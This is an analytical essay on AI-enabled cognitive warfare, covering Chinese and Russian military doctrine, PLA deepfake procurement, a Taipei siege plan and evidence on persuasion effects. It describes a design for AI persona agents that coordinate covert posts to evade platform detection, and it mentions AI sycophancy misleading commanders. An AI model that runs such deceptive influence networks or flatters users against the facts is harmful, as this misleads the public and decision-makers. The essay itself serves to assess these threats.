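# Can AI-enabled cognitive warfare win conflicts by shaping adversary minds?

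## What Chinese and Russian military writers claim

Cognitive warfare is the use of information and other means in a conflict to change how an adversary perceives, reasons and decides. The means range from leaflets and loudspeakers to forged video, and some writers include lasers and sound weapons. The term spread over the past decade or so, largely through Chinese military writing. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025) notes that there is still no common understanding of it, and no agreement that a separate "cognitive domain" of war exists. Influence operations are narrower. They are organised, often covert efforts to sway a target audience, for example through fake accounts or forged documents. Both have drawn new attention because AI systems can now write, speak and draw well enough to pass for people, in any quantity and at little cost.

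Some Chinese and Russian officers and military academics believe that a state can win wars by shaping its enemies' minds, or can at least win them with fewer resources. Their writings tend to combine three claims that need different evidence. The strongest is that influence alone can make an enemy give in. A weaker claim is that influence helps force work faster or with fewer resources, for instance by weakening the will to fight, which is the readiness of soldiers, citizens and leaders to keep resisting despite their losses. The third is that false information can steer the decisions of a commander or a government. If a forged report sent a brigade to the wrong bridge, that would be good evidence that deception works, but not that propaganda can make a country surrender.

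### From the Three Warfares to the cognitive domain

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, organised its older ideas on influence under the name "Three Warfares" in the early to mid 2000s. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023) describes the three in *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. Psychological warfare targets enemy decision-makers and troops, public opinion warfare targets the enemy's population and international audiences, and legal warfare uses the law to justify China's actions and discredit the enemy's.

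The ambitions at that stage were fairly modest. In *Science of Campaigns*, a 2006 PLA textbook, Zhang Yuliang describes two kinds of psychological attack: deceiving enemy commanders into making mistakes, and using propaganda to break their troops' morale. Both are meant to create favourable conditions for a military campaign, and he does not suggest that they might make the campaign unnecessary.

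PLA theorists increasingly divide war into physical, information and cognitive domains, the last being the space of perception, belief and judgement. Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming, of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, popularised the idea in their 2014 book *Command of the Mind*. In a 2017 newspaper article, Zeng listed four tactics: manipulating perception through propaganda, cutting a people off from its historical memory, changing how its elites think, and taking apart the symbols of national identity. The aim is to get a country to abandon its own political path, so that the attacker wins "without fighting". *Cognitive Warfare* (Cheatham, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) quotes a forecast by He Fuchu, a vice president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, that "the human brain will become a new combat space."

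Zeng and Shi's main historical example is the collapse of the Soviet Union, which they attribute to a long, planned American attack on Soviet beliefs. The example is weak support for their claims because the collapse has many possible causes and the supposed victory was American rather than Chinese. Civilian scholars continue to point to Western cognitive warfare. 王 and 丁 (2026), in *大国博弈中的认知战*, an article on cognitive war between great powers, present it as a Western instrument against China and then discuss building a Chinese system.

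Since the late 2010s the PLA has usually called its version of cognitive warfare "cognitive domain operations" (认知域作战), which target the thinking of enemy leaders, troops and populations. The concept has no official definition, and its advocates disagree about its scale. Zeng writes about whole societies. Guo Yunfei, writing in 2020 when he was president of the PLA's Information Engineering University, was more interested in technology that acts on individuals, though he too thought the brain might become the main battlefield of future wars.

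In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) reconstructs the reasoning behind cognitive warfare from a group of PLA researchers. They hold that modern war is a contest between systems of forces, sensors and headquarters, and that the best victory destroys as little as possible. They argue that any war short of annihilation ends when the losing side decides to accept defeat, so the real target is the mind that makes that decision.

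Most of this is hard to dispute, but the argument only identifies a target, the enemy's decision to surrender. A sunk fleet, a blockade and an empty treasury also affect that decision. Whether messages do so more cheaply than shells is a question of fact that the argument doesn't address.

One claim is that AI will make minds a more important target in war. PLA writers expect "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), in which AI drives information, decisions and weapons. Sun Wei, writing in a Chinese military journal in 2019, expected machines to take most of the losses in such a war. Destroyed equipment would then be a poor measure of who was winning, and attacks would shift towards the enemy's leaders and the psychology of its soldiers and civilians. But machine losses could just as easily make civilians a less useful target, because they have less reason to press for peace when their side loses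 drones instead of soldiers.

### Five steps, and what AI is meant to add

The PLA has published no formal doctrine for running a psychological operation, but Liao Dongsheng, a leading PLA specialist, described a working process in a 2016 book. Beauchamp-Mustafaga uses that process to sort the technologies that interest Chinese researchers.

The process starts with collecting information on the target and its surroundings. PLA authors want to use large-scale data analysis for this, and some wrote in 2023 about using it to build "personalized user portraits". The PLA also seems more likely to be using language models, the programs behind chatbots, for this step than for later ones. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a security company's study, judges that the PLA very likely adopted models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek early in 2025 and is probably using them for intelligence work. That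 judgement rests partly on a contractor's claim to have supplied one. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List*, a study of PLA purchasing by a Georgetown University centre, also finds signs that the PLA uses Chinese language models. Neither finding is specific to psychological operations.

Since at least 2005, PLA researchers have wanted what they call synthetic information, meaning fakes built around a core of real material. One proposed use was a video of an enemy leader giving his troops false orders. Generative AI makes such forgeries quick and cheap to produce, and it can fit the wording to the reader. It also helps with the PLA's shortage of people who know foreign languages and societies well, which PLA authors often complain about.

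The content then has to reach the target. In 2022 Long Yameng and Zhou Yang called for "social bots", accounts run by software, to overwhelm an enemy's social networks with "information bombing". A year later, researchers at an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA envisioned subtler bots with settled personalities and opinions, which would answer other users and keep up long conversations. Other authors hoped to divide a society further by sorting people into small groups that hear only what they find agreeable.

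Zeng acknowledges that the attacker has least control over what the target does with the message. The proposed remedy is cognitive modelling, which uses a computer model to predict how a person or group will take in information and react. *基于自然语言处理技术的认知域对抗仿真建模与应用研究* (Li Ming, 2025), a paper from the National University of Defense Technology, describes a simulation of cognitive confrontation built on language-processing software. Such a model may be useful for training staff, but its forecasts can be no better than its builders' knowledge of how real people react under pressure, and the builders lack that knowledge.

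The attacker then compares the target's behaviour with the intended effect, revises the message and sends it again. The main tool for this is data analysis. Some researchers also propose brain imaging, though an enemy general is unlikely to agree to a scan. Software can count shares, replies and angry words almost instantly, but a soldier's willingness to hold a trench leaves no such trace. Fast feedback may therefore produce posts that people share more but that change nothing else.

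The most complete plan for automating the process comes from Li Bicheng, who spent most of his career in PLA research institutes and later became a professor at Huaqiao University. In *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023) trace his work on "online public opinion struggle" back to at least 2016. In 2019, Li and a co-author from Base 311, the PLA's only known unit for influence operations, complained that automated posts were mechanical. The posts showed no trace of a writer's personality, occupation or age, so platforms found and deleted them.

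He proposed a network of software agents, each with its own character. A command centre sends an agent a picture of the current debate and an order that sets the topic, style and emotional tone. The agent chooses a text-generating model that suits the order and its character, then writes a post. It adjusts its timing and method as opinion changes, publishes according to its established habits, and coordinates with the other agents so that the posts seem to come from many separate people who agree independently.

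The technology of 2019 could not do this convincingly. Generative AI has since solved the writing problem, and Marcellino and colleagues expected language models to help with timing, publishing and coordination as well. The design takes the state of online discussion as its input and produces more online discussion. It does not show how that discussion would lead to a vote, a desertion or a surrender, and better models do not fill that gap. This was also only a design, and early in 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations.

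Not all PLA writers are equally enthusiastic about these ideas. Hu Xiaofeng, one of the best known, advised in 2023 against both underestimating and overestimating generative AI, and pointed to problems with training data, transparency and trust. In January 2025, he and Rong Ming discussed artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people in every area, in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an essay for the military newspaper *PLA Daily*. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, Takagi (2026) reviewed that newspaper's theory essays from 2023 and 2024 and found that their discussion of AI was mainly about unmanned weapons, battlefield awareness and help with decisions. When the essayists discussed cognitive operations, they mostly had mass persuasion in mind rather than a sudden psychological collapse.

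Research from 2025 and 2026 uses the term "cognitive warfare" for several different kinds of work. *认知域作战中听觉刺激智能化系统模型建构应用研究* (2026) concerns a system that monitors soldiers' bodies and mental states and adjusts sounds to suit them, which has little to do with persuasion. The civilian scholars 贾 and 王 (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, on generative AI and international security, agree that the technology makes cognitive warfare more effective and quicker to evolve, but they also expect it to pollute the information everyone relies on in a lasting way and to raise the risk of conflict between states.

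### A plan for Taipei

A March 2025 article on "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare" (大型城市全域失能战) shows most clearly how these ideas might fit into an actual war. It appeared in *Military Art*, a journal that China's Central Military Commission oversees and that circulates only in restricted military channels. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga describe its contents in *Total War on Taipei* (2026). The writers include Li Hengrui and Cheng Jinming of the Academy of Military Science and Wang Haiyuan of a command college of the People's Armed Police. They never name the city, but their references to intervention by a "strong enemy" and to China's legal claims leave little doubt that they mean Taipei.

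They propose three efforts against the city:

- **Blockade.** Chinese forces stop supplies from reaching the city and attack aid on its way. They also cut the flow of information, with strikes on command centres and communication hubs, and with jamming, cyberattacks and deepfakes (AI-forged video or sound) directed at military systems, news networks and social media.
- **Precision strikes.** Drones and special forces kill commanders and the operators of critical equipment. Artillery hits runways, electrical substations and sewage plants. Power plants, reservoirs and air traffic control towers are off the list, because an occupier would need them and they are slow to rebuild.
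- **Cognitive attack.** Propaganda presents Beijing's cause as just and Taiwan's leaders as corrupt. Recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and "information munitions" hidden in videos on platforms such as Meta and TikTok put soldiers and civilians into separate information bubbles.

All three are meant to break Taipei's will to fight and bring a quick surrender, without destroying the defending army or occupying the whole city. The article is a proposal, not doctrine, but Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga take it seriously because of the journal that published it, the posts its writers hold and its fit with China's official strategy.

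Li, Cheng and their colleagues treat cognitive effects as equal in importance to firepower, and in places they treat firepower as a means of producing those effects. But they do not expect videos alone to take Taipei. Their plan rests on the claim that influence makes force work faster. Carrying it out would be a poor test even of that claim, because if a city without power, supplies or commanders gave up, it would be hard to tell what the videos had contributed. Two parts of the plan also conflict, since it calls for disrupting the city's social media and for using social media to reach its people.

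Chinese military analysts take their model of successful deception from the war in Ukraine. Early in 2022, American officials said publicly that the war would probably end quickly. According to Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, the analysts now call that assessment a "cognitive smoke bomb" meant to make Russia underestimate Ukrainian forces. The statements would have looked the same if the officials had simply been mistaken. But Soviet theorists had worked out the method the analysts describe decades earlier, which is to give an opponent the premises and let him draw the fatal conclusion himself.

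### Reflexive control

Reflexive control is a Soviet and Russian theory of feeding an opponent prepared information so that he voluntarily makes the decision you want. Soviet research on it began in the early 1960s. Vladimir Lefebvre, its best-known theorist, defined it as a process in which one enemy gives another the reasons on which the second will base its decision. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) collects Russian officers' views of the theory.

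Colonel S. Leonenko wrote in 1995 that every commander has a "filter", a stock of concepts, knowledge and experience he uses to separate useful information from useless and true from false. The main task is to find the weak point in that filter. Unlike mass propaganda, this requires close study of one opponent, including his habits and psychological weaknesses.

Major General M. D. Ionov grouped the methods under four headings:

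- **Pressure**, such as shows of force, ultimatums, raised alert levels and limited strikes.
- **False information about the situation**, such as dummy installations, weakness on display in a strong place, or secret documents "lost" on purpose.
- **Interference with the enemy's way of deciding**, for example by publishing a distorted doctrine or by striking key figures in his command system.
- **Interference with his timing**, chiefly by surprise, so that he decides in haste.

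Colonel S. A. Komov's list from the 1990s overlaps with this one and adds some subtler tricks, such as passing off preparations for an attack as routine training and persuading a member of an alliance that its interests lie elsewhere. Both officers freely combine messaging with military force, and much of what Ionov calls "information" is military action that the enemy is meant to see.

Thomas's most vivid case is from Moscow in October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building. Police let demonstrators overrun a communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation in which two officers discussed storming the building and killing "the Chechen", meaning parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out and urged the crowd to seize the television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds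 to act against them. Thomas got the story from an interior ministry lieutenant. It may be accurate, but the two besieged politicians had a large crowd outside and might have done the same without the broadcast.

An invented example shows how the method works and how it can fail. A defender has one brigade to guard two approaches, north and south. He will guard the north only if he thinks an attack there is more likely than not. He puts the chance at 40%, so he stations the brigade in the south, where the attacker plans to strike. To draw the brigade away, the attacker parades a column of tanks in the north.

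Suppose the defender believes he would see such a column in 70% of real northern attacks and 20% of southern ones. In 100 wars that begin like this one, he would expect 40 northern attacks, 28 of them with a column, and 60 southern attacks, 12 of them with a column. Northern attacks make up 28 of the 40 wars with a column, so seeing one raises his estimate of a northern attack from 40% to 70%. He sensibly decides to move the brigade north, which leaves the south open. The final estimate matters more than the size of the rise, because a feint that raised it from 40% to 49% would have changed his beliefs but left the brigade where it was.

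If the defender suspects a feint, the column may not sway him. If he thinks an attacker bound for the south would parade it as often as one bound for the north, 70% of the time, he learns nothing from the column. In 100 such wars, it would appear before 28 northern attacks and 42 southern ones, so his estimate of a northern attack is still 40% and the brigade stays. If he also reasons that an attacker really bound for the north would hide its tanks, and would show a column only 30% of the time, his estimate falls to 12 in 54, or about 22%, and the feint has made him more confident that the attack will come in the south. With the original figures, the feint works only if he thinks a southern attacker would stage one less than about 47% of the time.

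Leonenko ranked these layers of suspicion by "degree of reflex". A side that ignores its opponent's thinking has a degree of zero. A side that models an opponent who is not modelling it back has a degree of one, and each further layer adds one. The trusting defender is at one, the attacker who exploits his trust is at two, and the defender who sees through it is at three. Under the theory, the side with the higher degree has the best chances, but neither side can observe the other's degree. Ionov warned that an enemy who discovers the manipulation may respond with countermeasures, and he thought that better reconnaissance made discovery more likely.

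Leonenko extended that worry to computers. He thought a machine that processes data quickly and calculates many options may expose a manipulation that would have fooled a tired staff officer. But he also thought a computer might accept a picture that an experienced officer would find odd, because it lacks human intuition. Thomas adds that Yugoslav decoys fooled NATO's sensors over Kosovo and drew NATO fire.

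Recent Russian writing on AI is more confident. In *Information Warfare in a Multipolar World*, Bazavluk and Kovalev (2025) write that AI can identify groups by their culture, politics and social position, and model how they are likely to react. They say it can also adjust a campaign as events unfold, create an impression of mass support or resistance, and even choose its own content and means of delivery. Modelling likely reactions is close to what Leonenko meant by studying the filter. But both are civilian academics, they offer no measurements, and they mostly describe these capabilities as a danger the United States poses to others. Their essay is therefore weak evidence of what Russian commanders plan to do.

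Chinese work has further explored Leonenko's question of what happens when the enemy relies on a machine for part of his thinking. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that PLA troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, insert corrupted data into an opponent's systems, and flood his computers with noise. Zhang, Shen and Chen (2025), in *基于大模型的指挥信息系统多模态欺骗对抗架构*, propose an architecture for deception and counter-deception involving command systems, using large models that handle several kinds of data at once.

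The PLA also worries about its own dependence on machines. Liu Zhen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that a *PLA Daily* writer considered "AI sycophancy" a severe threat to command decisions. The term refers to the tendency of models to agree with their users even against the facts. A commander who already leaned towards the north might move his brigade there after asking such a system for its opinion, even without an enemy feint.

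## How Western analysts judge these claims

In his RAND study of Chinese psychological warfare, Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that most of the technologies he surveyed, even if China made them work, were unlikely to change its strategic behaviour fundamentally or have major implications for the United States. His worst case was that China's leaders could deceive themselves by putting too much faith in these technologies. He finished the research in December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT appeared.

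### How a false belief could start a war

Beauchamp-Mustafaga sketched several futures. In the mildest, the PLA continues much as it has since the mid-2000s, with propaganda aircraft and perhaps text messages to enemy troops, which would matter mainly near China's borders. In another, the PLA turns forged recordings and social media manipulation into a leading tool of national power. He expected this shift to raise the threat only marginally. Forgeries work only if their targets act on them, and the United States and its allies can check suspicious intelligence more carefully.

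He worried most about a future in which the PLA feeds the mass of data China has collected on foreign leaders and societies into cognitive models, and China's leaders conclude that they can predict or shape what an enemy government will decide. The models would need some apparent successes to convince the leaders, but they would not need to be right in a war. He thought the idea might appeal to a Communist Party whose Marxism inclines it to look for scientific laws in warfare.

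Leaders who believed this would underestimate the toll of a war. They might threaten Taiwan, or begin strikes, because they expected its forces to collapse early. They might also strike only a few key points and leave most of Taiwan's troops alone. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggests they could test the method first by seizing the Pratas Islands, a small group that Taiwan controls. If the enemy did something the models had not predicted, China's leaders would be in a crisis with a plan for controlling escalation that no longer fit events, and he thinks they might respond unpredictably. He sees the chance to surprise Beijing as an opportunity for Washington, but a surprise could also set off this reaction.

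A hypothetical example shows why belief in the capability matters more than the capability itself. Suppose a government values a quick enemy surrender at 10, a long war at −20 and peace at 0. Attacking is better than peace, on average, only if the chance of a quick surrender is above two-thirds. The real chance is 30%, so an attack has an expected value of −11 and the government should stay at peace. But if its psychological warfare staff report that their campaign has raised the chance to 80%, the expected value appears to be 4, and the government attacks even though the campaign may not have changed anyone's mind in the enemy country.

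This argument holds even if AI persuades people poorly, because the harm comes from overestimating it. But it does require people in power to believe that AI persuades well, and there is little evidence that they do. Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not tell whether the most ambitious PLA researchers represented mainstream thought or were "outliers competing for resources". China's leaders would also hear from officers who judge military strength by ships and missiles. And governments have started wars in the hope of a quick collapse without relying on any cognitive model, so AI would be a new reason to make a mistake that governments already make.

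### What the PLA has tried to buy

By February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga took the tools themselves more seriously. He told the US congressional commission that China's past online influence operations had performed only moderately but were improving, perhaps partly because of generative AI. He expected the main gain to come from fake accounts that are harder to spot because they can write naturally and answer questions, even if their arguments are no better than before. He thought the original ChatGPT would be more than adequate for the PLA's basic needs.

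Beauchamp-Mustafaga offered several explanations for the lack of direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI in this way. Such use might not have appeared in public sources, or the PLA might have been slow to adopt the technology or decided it was not worth pursuing. Censorship is another possible obstacle. When some Chinese experts asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from, it answered "China", and an officer might well avoid a tool that could publish such a sentence under his authority. Beauchamp-Mustafaga took Beijing's continued spending as a sign that it considers influence operations worthwhile, but also suggested that officials may be wasting money on them to please Xi Jinping, in which case the size of the budget is weak evidence of results.

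Later that year, *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, examined the career of the researcher who had designed a network of automated propagandists. RAND's *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), a newsletter summary, described China's results so far as limited and said that generative AI could improve them dramatically. The Washington Times (2024) went further, reporting that the PLA had begun using AI for this work, but the passage it quotes from the researchers refers only to "Beijing" using openly available models. Several Chinese ministries and party departments probably run influence operations, so the passage does not show whether the PLA was using AI for them.

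PLA purchasing documents are better evidence. CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library", replace faces and heads in videos, and generate artificial scenes with voices. The PLA also wanted protection against such forgeries, and one request specified four detection models and three sets of test data. Another request was for a system that would use language models to collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse possible targets. The PLA also sought a platform to simulate how information and opinions spread through online social networks.

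Some of this equipment was for use inside China. One request was for portable deepfake systems for Tibet, and another was for ones that would work alongside translation loudspeakers and drones that broadcast to crowds.

So parts of the PLA wanted deepfake tools and were ready to pay for them, which is more than Beauchamp-Mustafaga could establish in early 2024. But the requests don't show that any tools were delivered, and none of these documents records an operation against a foreign public. Most of the requests CSET studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which CSET interprets as a sign of experiments and prototypes. The collection contains no classified documents, so larger programmes may exist. The findings are also hard for outsiders to check, because the requests are no longer online and CSET withholds the references.

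In April 2026, CSET researchers wrote in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the PLA was adopting commercially available language models, so a shortage of suitable software is unlikely to hinder influence operations.

In September 2024, an American intelligence official told reporters that AI was "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", according to The Washington Times. Models have improved so much since then that the "not yet" may be out of date. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War* (Gershaneck, 2026) reports that the US intelligence agencies' 2025 annual threat assessment judged that the PLA probably plans to use language models to create fake news, imitate personas and carry out deception. That judgement is about Chinese intentions, not about whether the fakes will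 change anyone's decision.

### Reading military journals

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, wrote in March 2026 that China has made significant progress in military AI, mainly in practical uses, but that intimidating an enemy's elites and directly manipulating its senior decision-makers remain largely theoretical. He also cites a report by Taiwan's National Security Bureau of a sharp rise in Chinese disinformation and bot activity in 2025, though this does not show that China's influence grew.

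Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of the 132 that mentioned AI, 40 discussed its use in military decision-making and 27 its use in unmanned weapons, while only 14 dealt with cognitive domain operations. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers and found a similar emphasis on hardware and data. The writers mostly wanted AI to connect sensors, units and weapons so that the PLA could find and strike targets more effectively.

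Takagi compares excessive faith in AI with the theory of the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet, who argued in the 1920s that bombers could win a war on their own by terrorising civilians. Takagi writes that no country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of strategic bombing, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. The comparison fits cognitive warfare even better than AI as a whole, because Douhet also promised to break a people's will without first defeating its army. It counts against the claim that influence alone can make an enemy give in, but much less against the claim that influence helps an army, since bombers proved very useful to armies. Takagi also warns against complacency, because Germany worked out its theory of fast armoured warfare in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive.

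Gershaneck, a former US Marine officer and now a visiting scholar in Taipei, sees much the same kind of material as evidence of an emergency. He calls Chinese cognitive warfare an "existential threat" to Taiwan and to democracies everywhere, and says its aim is "mind control". The methods he lists include AI-written propaganda and deepfakes, but also bribery, military intimidation and assassination. He particularly stresses "NeuroStrike", a label for weapons that would use microwaves or other energy to impair an enemy's thinking.

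Gershaneck's article is a good guide to what Chinese writers hope to achieve, but a weaker one to what China can do. His account of NeuroStrike relies partly on congressional testimony about illnesses among American officials, and the cause of those illnesses is still disputed. Even if such weapons work, they injure an officer's brain rather than persuade him, so they would be little evidence of an ability to influence people. Claims of mind control are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion of J. Michael Cole, an analyst Gershaneck cites, that Beijing had failed to win over Taiwan's people and had turned to undermining their institutions instead.

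All these analysts depend heavily on what Chinese officers publish. Officers who want money for a laboratory have good reason to describe its future products as decisive, as do editors who want to follow Xi's priorities to publish such claims. Counting articles reduces the risk of being misled by one enthusiast, but it measures attention to the subject rather than skill at it. Public newspapers may also leave out the most sensitive work. The restricted-circulation article on subduing Taipei is therefore somewhat more useful, because its writers could speak more freely, though it too was only a proposal.

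Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga conclude from that article that wargames of a war over Taiwan should include attacks on morale and no longer treat will to fight as a fixed input. They also want the games to include the Taiwanese agency that organises civilian mobilisation, as well as measures of social resilience from National Taiwan University. Most public American analyses and wargames of such a war concentrate on ships, missiles and aircraft. Studies of Taiwan's will to fight usually rely on surveys that ask people how they would behave in an imagined war.

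Beauchamp-Mustafaga is more worried here than in his first report, though the two positions are compatible. He and Wang discuss propaganda combined with a blockade and air strikes, and they describe the Chinese goals as aspirational but "not necessarily distant". China has yet to show that its military and civilian agencies can coordinate such a campaign. They suggest watching whether the idea appears in exercises for a war over Taiwan, and whether China keeps investing in the tools needed to carry it out.

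A wargame can show whether a deepfake's effect on morale would change the outcome of a conflict, but it can't measure that effect, because its designers have to supply the number. Players could run the same blockade several times, assuming that propaganda has no effect, a small effect or a large one. If the city runs out of food on the same day and surrenders each time, the propaganda hardly matters. If it holds out in some runs and surrenders in others, analysts know which assumption needs better evidence. The method could also mislead Chinese planners, because a PLA game that assumed a large effect would produce easy victories, which its sponsors might mistake for proof.

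### NATO's concept and its critics

NATO has built its own cognitive warfare concept through Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that prepares the alliance for future wars. According to the command's *Workshop* (2022), three research workshops that year drew 167 people from 20 member countries and other NATO bodies. The command's *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024) describes the concept as mainly defensive, meant to help counter opponents who spread lies to divide the allies and undermine public trust in NATO.

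The official definition starts with activities meant to affect attitudes and behaviour, which a state coordinates with its other instruments of power. 360isr's *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do* extends this to protecting and improving the thinking of friendly audiences as well as disrupting that of enemies. This is a broad definition, and NATO Allied Command Transformation even includes Chinese smart bracelets that monitor soldiers' mental state, alongside public opinion, psychological operations and legal influence. The last three are the PLA's Three Warfares, which are more than twenty years old.

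Senior figures at the command make large claims for cognitive warfare. Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, quotes the command's head, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who calls it "the defining security challenge of our time". Krewson designed the concept and Vandier's headquarters develops it, so their enthusiasm warrants a little skepticism, as a PLA researcher's would. The alliance as a whole has been more careful. A report on the subject from NATO's chief scientist carries a notice that it does not represent the alliance's official position.

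Critics say that much of cognitive warfare is psychological operations under a new name. Deppe and Schaal (2024), two political scientists at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, examined NATO's concept. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* reports that they criticised it for "conceptual stretching", meaning that it has become so broad that it is hard to distinguish from related concepts. Even Gershaneck, who offers his own definition, concedes that none is commonly accepted.

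The US Army officer Cole Livieratos makes the charge more bluntly in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*. He argues that psychological operations applied to a conventional war look almost exactly like what people now call cognitive warfare. He worries that the Pentagon can use the new label to avoid asking why its earlier influence programmes disappointed. Those programmes had few defenders, and Congress cut the military's budget for information operations by 74% between 2009 and 2015. In the 2026 defence authorisation act, Congress required the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare and explain how it differs from existing activities.

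Defenders reply that its aim sets cognitive warfare apart. *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, an article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, quotes Bernard Claverie and François du Cluzel, who say the effect on the mind is the objective of the action, not a by-product. But a leaflet urging soldiers to desert also aims to affect the mind, and armies dropped those long before anyone spoke of a cognitive domain.

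Gershaneck's case is stronger on scale and personal targeting. Software can now study millions of people and write to each of them differently, which was impossible with leaflets. But personal targeting is older than this technology. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces sent emails and text messages to Iraqi commanders, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga cites a 2016 PLA article that rated them above tens of millions of leaflets. AI makes it easier to target a whole army or a whole country this way. Gershaneck also argues that the use of neuroscience is new. He is right if such weapons exist, but that would be a reason to put them in a separate category.

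Measurement is a harder problem than naming. An essay in Small Wars Journal points out that analysts cannot directly observe beliefs, attention or reasoning and must infer them from what people say and do. Anyone who claims a cognitive effect should therefore state the input, the output, the mental process that supposedly connects them and the evidence. Livieratos doubts that armies can do this in combat. Suppose an enemy general orders a retreat six hours late. False reports may have confused him, but his radios may also have failed, or he may not have slept for two days. Livieratos still thinks influence may have significant effects that nobody will ever be able to measure.

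A broad definition makes this worse. If cognitive warfare includes every action meant to affect an enemy's attitudes, then it includes any naval blockade whose planners hope hunger will make people want peace. A surrender would then count as a success for cognitive warfare even if nobody under the blockade had believed any propaganda.

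## How far AI can change minds and behaviour

A surrender can have many causes, but an experiment can isolate the effect of a message. Researchers show the message to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with a control group that doesn't see it. The persuasion effect is the average change in attitude or behaviour that the message causes. If 52% of people who saw an advertisement support a policy, against 50% of those who didn't, the effect is 2 percentage points. Armies don't let researchers run such trials on soldiers in combat, so most of the evidence comes from voters and survey participants, who have much less to lose.

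### Mass persuasion before AI

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine of their own. The studies measured how mail, phone calls, home visits and advertisements from real campaigns affected people's choice of candidate. In general elections, contact during the last two months had an average effect of 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence. Their own studies tested doorstep conversations and again found an average effect of zero.

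Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain this lack of effect, because the other side didn't know which voters were in the control group. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by election time voters have a party label to guide them and have already heard most of the arguments. On ballot measures, which have no party label, campaigns moved opinion by about 3 points. Contact months before a general election also often worked when researchers measured the effect immediately, but it had disappeared in the studies that measured again later.

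People well into a war are probably more like voters in the last weeks of a campaign, since they know which side they are on and have heard the arguments for each. At the start of a surprise attack, however, people have little other information, and a forged order to stand down only has to be believable for a few hours.

Even if the average effect is small, a few susceptible people could be strongly affected. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such people in 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants saw some of 49 real campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement as a control. The campaign advertisements moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish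 from zero. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and praise, and in contested and safe states. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) then tested advertisements outside a survey, with more than 1.1 million showings, and again estimated a small effect on vote share.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relationship between exposure to covert Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting, although hiding who sent a foreign message might make it more persuasive. They linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald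 Trump, saw the most. In the last month before the election, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The study was observational, so it can't rule out a small effect, and it covered only one platform. The researchers' own centre adds that the campaign may have had other consequences.

The classic study of soldiers, Shils and Janowitz's *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), asks why the German army fought on so stubbornly. They wrote that Nazi convictions sustained its tenacity "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Library of Social Science, *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016). The soldier's immediate group mattered more, because it gave him comradeship and esteem. Shils and Janowitz thought his ties to this group explained much about which appeals he answered and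 why he surrendered.

This would explain why Allied propaganda had little effect while units held together, since leaflets attacking Hitler targeted a belief that did not keep most men fighting. It also suggests that propaganda should work better once shelling and retreat have broken up the group, which supports the claim that influence helps force rather than replacing it. But Peter Weidenreich, who worked from wartime interrogations of German prisoners, listed faith in Hitler alongside comradeship, fear and good leadership as reasons the men fought.

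### Arguing with a machine

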